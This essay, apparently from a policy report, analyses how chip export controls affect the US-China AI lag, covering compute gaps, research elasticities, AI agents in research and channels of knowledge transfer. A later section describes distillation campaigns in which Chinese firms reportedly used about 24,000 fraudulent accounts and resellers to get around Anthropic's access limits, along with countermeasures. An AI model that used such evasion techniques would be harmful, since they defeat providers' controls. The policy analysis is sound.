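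The leader's advantage shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. The follower can eventually match the leader on such tasks even if its training compute stays far smaller.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* extends this argument to language models in general. It compares the largest developers, whose training compute grows fivefold a year, with someone who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The large developers' advantage in loss, the error in predicting text, grows at first but eventually shrinks, because each multiplication of compute removes less error than the last.

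In the same example, however, the small developer's lag grows by nearly six months every year. With algorithms improving 2.8x a year, the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the small developer's about fourfold. Both results can be true because the leader's extra months bring ever smaller reductions in error.

Whether a small difference in loss matters depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues note that a slight edge can decide the outcome in trading or litigation, where the value comes from beating an opponent. Some abilities also appear only once a model passes a threshold of performance. As the leader's advantage in loss shrinks, followers can therefore be expected to become good enough for many commercial uses, but they may still be at a disadvantage in a military contest.

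### Which compute gap to use

National totals can be misleading because companies in each country split their chips among many projects. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 per cent. A fivefold gap would mean a lag of about seven months at the rates used above, but the group's scenario has China only three to six months behind through 2028.

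The lag is shorter in the scenario because Beijing puts two-thirds of China's compute into one national project, which gives that project 10 per cent of the world total. The leading American project has 15 to 20 per cent, because the rest of America's chips belong to its competitors or are used for other work. The American project therefore has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, which the formula converts to about two or three months. A knowledge delay of three to seven months would account for the rest of the lag.

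By contrast, the compute ratios reported so far for individual companies would imply lags of ten to 20 months, longer than most measurements show. AI Futures Project put DeepSeek at barely 1 per cent of world compute and OpenAI at 5 to 10 per cent. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American companies had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones.

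Part of the discrepancy probably comes from comparing total compute when the formula needs training compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half for serving users. A Chinese company with fewer users could put a larger share of its chips into training, so the gap in training compute would be smaller than the gap in total compute.

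China could probably still assemble a project on the scale of a leading American developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Its smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million at that time, excluding compute rented abroad. A project using two-thirds of that would have about 1.3 million, more than Anthropic. Concentrating this many chips would take them away from China's other developers and from users, and linking scattered chips of different makes would be difficult.

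Like a one-time cut in chips, concentrating a country's chips in one project changes the project's level of compute but not its growth rate. If the project's share of world compute rose from 1 to 10 per cent, it would gain about ten months on the leader. The country could not repeat this gain once it had pooled most of its chips.

American compute could become more concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of the world's operating AI compute at 15 to 20 per cent at the end of 2025. If their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years. That would add three months to the lag of a rival whose share stayed the same, even if the controls didn't change.

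### What happens when the assumptions fail

Compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies could sustain fivefold growth in training compute for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training, but that this growth must eventually slow. If both sides' training compute grew 2.5x a year and algorithms still improved 3x a year, a sevenfold compute gap would mean a lag of 11.6 months, compared with 8.6 months under fivefold growth.

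Algorithmic progress might slow too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute for experiments as the only input to algorithmic research and allows for new ideas getting harder to find. In such a model, halving the growth rate of experimental compute eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress. With both rates halved, a sevenfold gap would mean a lag of 17 months, and each month of knowledge delay would still add 0.4 months. A general slowdown in compute would therefore make an existing chip advantage last longer. The advantage would shrink faster if AI systems sped up algorithmic research without needing more chips, a possibility the model excludes.

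The formula also gives both sides the same algorithmic progress, but a chip shortage could slow the follower's research in particular. The follower could also make its own discoveries, as Gan's model allows, rather than only receiving the leader's methods d years late.

Methods may save more compute in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer. In the extreme case, where all apparent algorithmic progress comes from this effect, a follower using the same methods is where the leader was 14.5 months ago, when the leader's training runs were a seventh of their present size. The difference is even greater if the follower is trying to reach a fixed target, because with frozen compute it would gain nothing from such methods and would never reach it. Better data and distillation work at smaller scales, so the true lag probably lies between 8.6 and 14.5 months if the other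 assumptions hold.

*Distillation can shorten the lag more for some capabilities than for others.* According to Epoch AI, when DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen models on DeepSeek-R1's answers, this reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score severalfold on a science test and by several orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. A threefold saving would reduce a sevenfold compute gap to 2.3x and the lag from 8.6 months to 3.8. A sevenfold saving would remove the lag.

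Distillation helps a follower less where the leader blocks the relevant answers or where a model has to learn by trial and error. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. The same compute gap could leave a follower level with the leader in mathematics but half a year behind in hacking.

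## Whether scarce compute slows a rival's own algorithm research

In the lag formula, both sides make the same algorithmic progress. But a follower with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so it might find fewer algorithmic improvements and fall further behind than the formula implies.

### What published methods cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute such discoveries take. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two strong open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their earlier versions. They range from the transformer to ways of splitting a model across thousands of chips. This selection leaves out methods that are widely cited but that no leading developer uses.

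For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments, including models trained only for comparison. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. DeepSeek's version of the mixture-of-experts design took about 1.2 × 10²³, roughly 3,000 times as many.

Barnett also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips for a short time. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no computation. Most of these nine rearrange the same arithmetic, so nobody had to train a model to check the result. Yet researchers tested one of the nine on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

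Barnett then checked how many of the innovations a cap on compute would have ruled out. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half, and so would a cap of eight H100s. China has far more hardware than that, so Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress there.

Among algorithmic innovations that took a significant amount of computation to develop, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations and use about 1,000 H100s for roughly a month. ChinaTalk puts Chinese compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for 2,800 such projects at once if China used its chips for nothing else.

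### What the published experiments leave out

Barnett's data show that China has enough compute to run almost any single experiment in the catalogue. But the number of discoveries it makes in a year also depends on how many experiments it can run. If one idea in 20 works, a developer will run about 19 failed experiments for each success. A follower with half the chips could still test any particular idea, but it would test about half as many in a year.

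Published papers rarely report failures, so Barnett treats the totals as a lower bound on what researchers used. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 similarly covers only the successful pre-training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

Many papers also omit the step that takes the most compute, which is confirming that a method still works in a large training run. Even the 10²⁴ operations projected for 2028 are a hundredth to a tenth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

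The half of the catalogue that fits under the GPT-2 cap is also mostly old. None of the eight innovations from 2024 would have fitted. The one that needed the least compute took about 2.8 × 10²¹ operations, and the other seven took at least 6.6 × 10²². Closed models may contain innovations that took even more compute, since Barnett could study only published methods.

Some biases in Barnett's data make algorithm research look more dependent on compute than it is. The researchers in the catalogue mostly had plenty of compute, so they had little reason to economise. With fewer chips, they could have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner. The data are therefore good evidence that chip controls can't stop Chinese algorithm research, but weak evidence that they don't slow it.

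### How research speed responds to compute

Economists describe the size of such a slowdown with an elasticity. The *research elasticity*, ε, is the percentage by which research speeds up when its compute rises by 1 per cent:

pace of research ∝ (research compute)^ε

Halving a company's research compute halves its pace of research if the elasticity of pace with respect to compute is 1, and has no effect if it is 0. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes an elasticity of one half, so a company must quadruple its research compute to double its pace.

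Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate the elasticity at about 0.67 from how AI companies split their research budgets between chips and researchers. A company that spends its budget well buys chips until another dollar spent on chips is worth no more than another dollar spent on researchers. In a competitive market, the share of the budget spent on chips then equals the elasticity. Ho and Whitfill estimate that share at 0.59 to 0.75.

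*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to American research of all kinds. Labour accounts for about 70 per cent of that spending, so the elasticity for everything else is only 0.3. AI companies spend a much larger share of their research money on equipment than a typical laboratory does, so Ho and Whitfill's figure probably fits them better.

| Research elasticity | Pace with half the compute | Pace with a seventh of the compute |
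|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (research of all kinds) | 81% | 56% |
| 0.5 (assumed) | 71% | 38% |
| 0.67 (AI companies' budgets) | 63% | 27% |

The table assumes that doubling both chips and researchers would double the pace of research. If large teams duplicate one another's work, the pace depends less on compute than these figures suggest.

If a rival's algorithm research slows, the gap between its algorithms and the leader's eventually stops widening. Ideas usually get harder to find as a field advances, so a follower with older algorithms has easier improvements left to make. One can calculate the gap's eventual size from the equations in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

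Suppose each year compute grows fivefold, algorithms improve threefold, and the number of researchers grows 2.3-fold, as OpenAI's staff did after 2022. Suppose also that a follower has as many researchers as the leader but a seventh of the compute, and learns nothing from the leader. With an elasticity of 0.67, the follower's algorithms are eventually 2.9 times less efficient than the leader's, and its lag rises from 8.6 months to about 13. With an elasticity of 0.3, its algorithms are 1.8 times less efficient and its lag is about 11 months.

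Slower research would thus delay even an isolated follower by only about three to five months. Chinese developers can read American papers and study American models, so their delay should be shorter.

### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

A follower might try to offset a chip shortage by hiring more researchers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds, though that figure doesn't show how many work in China. How much extra researchers would help depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other.

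Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula:

research input = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is the number of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. If σ is above 1, chips and researchers are substitutes. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. The next table shows what a follower with a seventh of the compute could do if γ is two-thirds.

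| Elasticity of substitution | Research input with as many researchers as the leader | Researchers needed to match the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 36% | 4 times as many |
| 1 | 27% | 49 times as many |
| Near 0 | 14% | No number is enough |

Whitfill and Wu's estimates fall at both ends of this table. They collected wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and studied how each company's compute per researcher changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Their basic model gives σ = 2.58. Their second model, which counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, gives σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

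The estimates diverge because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Suppose a unit of compute costs $10 and a near-frontier experiment takes ten units, or $100. Some years later a unit costs $1, but models have grown so much that the experiment takes 1,000 units, or $1,000. Companies now spend a larger share of their budgets on compute. If compute is measured in units, its price fell as that share rose, as would happen if chips could replace researchers. But if it is measured in experiments, its price rose along with the share, as would happen if researchers could do little without compute.

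The data are too limited to show which measure is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio also seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

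The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward and to 0.89 with a different measure of chip prices. A value of 0.89 would make chips and researchers weak complements. Ho and Whitfill suggest a more direct test, in which a company would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover.

Even if chips and researchers are complements, scarce compute may still leave room for much faster progress. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, shows that with ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.83, unlimited research labour would speed up progress about 30-fold with today's compute. This ceiling is proportional to compute, so a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute could reach at most about four times the leader's present pace.

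*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* adds that σ describes research at one moment, while each discovery makes the same chips more productive later. A method that halves the compute needed to train a model lets a follower run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. But if useful experiments have to keep up with the largest models, that gain disappears as those models improve.

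How much scarce compute slows a rival's algorithm research therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can identify the methods that work in large training runs. Josephson calls this question a key crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which means that small experiments can undervalue methods like it.

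OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an unusual case in which researchers lost access to their largest models. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted experiments on its new Astra models for security reasons, and the compute devoted to them fell by 59 per cent in a week. Increased work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline. The researchers found other work to do, but OpenAI does not report whether those experiments were as useful.

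### Whether scarcity makes developers more inventive

Some writers think chip controls have helped Chinese algorithm research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that hardware limits forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficient methods, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as examples of innovation under constraint.

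DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, whose slower networking can leave chips waiting for one another in a large training run. According to CSIS, many of DeepSeek's improvements are well suited to this problem. The controls therefore probably influenced what DeepSeek worked on.

It is much less clear that DeepSeek discovered more than it would have with better chips. CSIS points out that American companies were also pursuing efficiency to save money, and that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was working on efficient computing before the controls began. High-Flyer also had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, and only four other companies in China had that many.

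DeepSeek was thus rich in chips by Chinese standards, and its research used them heavily. It developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for V3, and four of those five are among the eight in the whole catalogue that took the most compute to develop. If scarcity were the main source of DeepSeek's ideas, its experiments would probably have used less compute.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has also said that American restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. Even if DeepSeek's engineers recovered all of this loss, the company would only match one with unrestricted chips. Liang has an interest in looser controls, but DeepSeek's reliance on compute-heavy experiments fits his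 complaint.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But chip companies may respond differently from AI developers, and neither spending nor patents measure how much their products improved. Mertens and colleagues provide more direct evidence on AI models. They found that DeepSeek got less out of its compute than Google or OpenAI did, though the margins of error were wide.

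Scarce compute probably steers Chinese researchers toward methods that save memory or work over slow networks. Such methods can offset part of a chip shortage, especially when American companies have little use for them. But when a method is useful on any hardware, American companies can adopt it as soon as DeepSeek publishes it.

### When AI systems do the research

So far, a follower has been able to make up for some missing chips with human researchers. That becomes harder as AI agents take over research tasks, because running the agents also takes chips.

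OpenAI's researchers already use a lot of this compute. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher's daily agent use would have cost a customer more than $600. OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, put the median at $2,400 a day. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

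At $2 an hour, the rental price that CSIS gives for an H800, $2,400 would pay for 50 chips for 24 hours. OpenAI's prices presumably include a profit, so the median researcher's agents probably need fewer than that. But in August, a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 a day.

Giving 50 chips to each of 1,000 researchers would take about 3 per cent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Giving 50 chips to each of just 200 researchers would take a fifth of the chips at a company with 50,000, the number that CSIS cites for DeepSeek in early 2025. Those chips would not be available for experiments, training or users.

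If AI systems eventually do all the research, the number of AI researchers will be the number of copies that a company's chips can run. A follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would then have a seventh as many AI researchers and could run a seventh as many experiments, even if its models were as good as the leader's. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, its research input would be a seventh of the leader's for any value of σ. Being able to substitute researchers for experiments easily would no longer help, because both depend on chips.

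Research has not reached that point. OpenAI says that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help. Tadepalli models this stage by dividing research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. The two kinds of task are complements, so people remain a bottleneck. As AI improves, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks, and a follower's human researchers make up for less of its chip shortage.

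OpenAI's staff seem to regard agents as a partial replacement for colleagues. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. The choice was hypothetical, so it is better evidence of what researchers expect from agents than of what agents contribute. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

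Better AI agents could in principle let a follower keep accelerating without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to accelerate without growth in compute or staff. It roughly estimates that the actual productivity gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, though rising. A follower with a fixed supply of chips therefore probably cannot yet rely on AI agents to keep accelerating.

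The H20s that China bought in large numbers are better suited to running agents than to training models, so counting H100-equivalents may overstate China's disadvantage in AI research labour, though not necessarily its disadvantage in large experiments.

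## How algorithmic knowledge reaches a rival, and what can limit it

A follower that can run few experiments of its own can still use the results of the leader's experiments. How much work the follower has left to do varies widely with the channel through which it gets this knowledge. The delays below are rough estimates, measured from when the follower gets the knowledge.

| Channel | What the follower gets | Delay before use | Compute it still needs |
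|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | A description of a method | Months | Experiments and a full training run |
| Proof that something works | A goal worth pursuing | Months | Research and a full training run |
| Open-weight models | A complete model | Days | Enough to run or adapt it |
| Distillation | Answers to train on | Weeks to months | A base model and further training |
| Researchers who change jobs | Know-how, including what failed | Months | Experiments and a full training run |
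| Stolen methods | Unpublished details | Months | A full training run |
| Stolen weights | A complete model | Days | Enough to run it |

### Papers, demonstrations and open models

Lennart Heim, then at RAND, calls new ideas "compute multipliers" in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. Publishing an idea gives everyone the multiplier, as happened with the transformer. But Heim noted in late 2024 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had largely stopped publishing detailed papers on model design about two years earlier. Much of the leader's most useful knowledge is therefore already secret, and Chinese companies now publish many of the detailed papers that Americans read.

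A follower that reads about a method still has to make it work. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They could skip many of those experiments if they could simply copy American methods. Epoch AI also cites an economic estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. Market value is a poor stand-in for compute, but an effect of that size is unlikely to offset a tenfold shortage of chips.

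Sometimes a follower learns only that something is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. DeepMind had not yet published the details, so the team knew only the outline of the design. Its model scored about 80 per cent on one measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half as much training compute. Several companies likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Export rules can do little to stop this, because a company reveals that something works as soon as it announces or sells it.

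Open-weight models spread the most knowledge, since anyone can run them, adapt them and train other models on their outputs. The strongest ones are now mostly Chinese, so much of this knowledge flows to the United States. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its own model, Inkling. Restricting American open-weight models would therefore withhold little from Chinese developers today. Open models also weaken other controls. CNAS notes that once one Chinese company has learned from an American model and openly released its own, every other Chinese company can learn from that one.

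### Researchers and theft

Researchers know things that papers omit, such as which promising ideas failed. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law protect specific information, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that they can't stop people from using general expertise in their next job. So far, the movement of researchers has probably helped the United States more than China. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay, and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs.

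More researchers could return to China. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) testified to a congressional commission that Beijing has used both inducements and coercion to bring researchers back, and that American policies have driven some foreign talent away. The number who return is a poor guide to how much knowledge is lost, because one researcher who knows why a large training run failed could save a company months.

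Stealing a trained model would be a much bigger shortcut. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but the result is a file, and Heim points out that whoever obtains it doesn't need those chips. The thief still needs chips to serve the model to many users, and the model becomes outdated as the leader improves. Stolen methods might be useful for longer because the thief can apply them to its next models, though each model takes a new training run.

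There is little public evidence of theft. A 2023 breach exposed details of OpenAI's internal AI work, and some of Anthropic's product code leaked in March 2026, but neither incident exposed model weights. Lohn's examples of how China has acquired AI are recruitment, smuggled chips and distillation. He expects the motive for theft to grow, partly because Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general sale, and a rival has more reason to steal a model it cannot buy or test.

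### What companies and governments alleged in 2026

Distillation doesn't require a leak or stolen weights. CNAS describes four ways to use a stronger model to train another: writing new training examples, writing out step-by-step reasoning, removing errors from existing data, and grading the answers of the model being trained. American developers hide much of their models' reasoning, partly to make it harder to train other models on it.

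In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies got around this restriction through resellers. It later accused Alibaba of similar activity between 22 April and 5 June. SCSP puts the total at 44.8 million exchanges or more.

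| Company | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Abilities the company reportedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, reasoning, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers |

These counts come from Anthropic and cover only activity it detected on its own models. Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, and OpenAI has described Chinese distillation as a "maturing ecosystem", according to CNAS.

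A distiller can react quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could compare the campaign's timing with MiniMax's product plans.

American officials went further than the companies. On 22 July the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the charge in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation, and added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic first named. The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy.

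The dates make some of these claims hard to accept as written. Fable 5 came out in June and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had about six weeks to collect answers and train on them. That is enough time to affect the last stages of training but not to build a frontier model. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but both came out months after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

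### How much compute distillation saves

A developer can transfer a lot of reasoning ability with little text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words), to teach R1's reasoning to several Qwen models that Alibaba had already trained. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9 per cent.

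Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so teaching the 32-billion-parameter model took roughly

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of R1's compute. But Alibaba had trained the underlying Qwen model on about 18 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as R1. Distillation replaced most of the work of learning to reason but almost none of the work of building the base model, so a follower without a good base model must train one or use someone else's.

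Chinese companies may have collected far more text than DeepSeek used in that example. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, roughly 40 to 100 times as much as DeepSeek used. Lambert thinks this could meaningfully improve a model, but warns that quantity is a crude measure because training on a strong model's answers sometimes makes the other model worse.

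Small experiments suggest that the benefit of training on another model's answers depends on the reasoning in those answers and the difficulty of the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 52 to 55 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, after training on worked solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. It scored 3 per cent after training on only questions and final answers. On MATH, which is harder, the worked solutions raised its score only from 11 per cent to between 12 and 16 per cent. The small model may have been too weak to follow the harder solutions.

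Distillation can also replace some reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that teaches models to reason. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models, in which one kind of distillation reached 74.4 per cent on AIME with 1,800 chip-hours, while reinforcement learning used 17,920. The student model attempts a problem, and the teacher model rates each token of the attempt. This requires the teacher's probabilities for each possible token, and Interconnects notes that developers who sell access to closed models don't provide the information needed. Alibaba had it because it owned the teacher. A Chinese company could use the same method with any open-weight model, but it couldn't get the tenfold saving in chip-hours by distilling Claude or GPT.

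Reinforcement learning can still produce a better model than distillation, which costs less. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a leading reinforcement-learning method reasoned more accurately than one trained by distillation.

The best evidence on general ability is indirect. Olmo 3, an open American model trained partly on other models' answers, outperformed the best open models of its size while using a sixth of the tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as the most that distillation could have contributed, because Olmo's developers made other improvements too. This fits Epoch's guess that distillation could narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

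### Whether distillation explains Chinese progress

Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, said in July that the American lead averaged six to nine months but could have been 12 to 18 without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). That would mean distillation halved the lead. Anthropic sells the models in question and wants the government to protect them, so the estimate needs independent support.

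CNAS offers some indirect evidence that distillation helps Chinese developers. Well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market probably wouldn't put so much effort into it if it brought them nothing, and some Chinese researchers have spoken of a reliance on shortcuts. China also has few firms that sell expert-written training data, so its developers may be getting that data from American models. But CNAS acknowledges that nobody can yet measure the effect well. A direct test would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars needed. Distillation would explain why Chinese models are closer to American ones in coding than in abstract reasoning, but so would a greater focus on coding by their developers.

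Sceptics who train models themselves think the effect of distillation is modest and shrinking. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that another model's answers help mainly at the start of post-training, by showing a model what good reasoning looks like. The model then goes through a long stage of reinforcement learning, where it has to learn from its own attempts. Developers now spend much more compute on this stage than they used to. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly concludes that frontier models' answers are a very good way to start teaching reasoning, but that losing them would not greatly hamper Chinese companies.

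DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, appears to have used Claude far less than MiniMax did, which is evidence against the view that distillation is decisive. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the examples DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models, and Interconnects expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. However, DeepSeek might have taken much more from other American companies, or from Anthropic without being caught.

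Distilled models can also surpass the models they were trained to imitate. A White House memorandum of April 2026 described distilled models as falling short of the originals, but Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking abilities of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. A company can surpass the original model only by doing further training of its own.

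The evidence better supports seeing distillation as a useful shortcut than as the core of Chinese AI development, which is how American agencies describe it. The shortcut probably matters most to smaller companies and to companies entering a field where they have little data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an effective ban would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Z.AI's missed release in November, which The Business Times linked partly to better defences against distillation, is consistent with this.

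Chip controls make distillation more attractive. When a Chinese company buys answers from Claude, American data centres do the computation, so Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute. Anthropic replies that a distiller still needs a minimum amount of compute to use the answers. Both points are right, so a follower with very few chips would benefit much less from distillation than one with a moderate shortage.

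### Measures against distillation

Developers look for large numbers of accounts sending similar requests, verify customers more strictly, and share warning signs with one another. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommended subtly changing answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. However, an honest user mistaken for a distiller would also get the worse answers.

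Chhabra said Anthropic was closing millions of accounts involved in distillation each week. This suggests both that enforcement is vigorous and that accounts are easy to replace. Cloud companies that resell American models often promise customers not to share their requests with the models' developers, so a developer may see only part of a distillation campaign. CNAS adds that companies are unsure how much antitrust and privacy law allows them to tell each other. Even perfect monitoring of accounts would not stop a distiller from buying conversations that other people have had with the models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct collection.

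The law had changed little by November 2026. In its memorandum, the White House promised to help companies defend themselves and to hold distillers accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish distillers. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill. A second bill would have the government's standards institute write guidance for companies (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

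Existing legal powers are poorly suited to stopping distillation. Lohn says it is uncertain whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it. The Commerce Department could put the Chinese companies on its Entity List, as Hansen proposes, but CNAS explains that the department does not treat answering a customer's requests as an export of a controlled item. A listing might therefore not stop an American company from serving them. CNAS wants the president to use emergency economic powers to ban such services. Martindale reports that China threatened countermeasures in September, so tougher action could also harm other areas of trade.

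### Controls on weights and access

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, now repealed, would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models. It would not have limited distillation, because a distiller never receives the weights.

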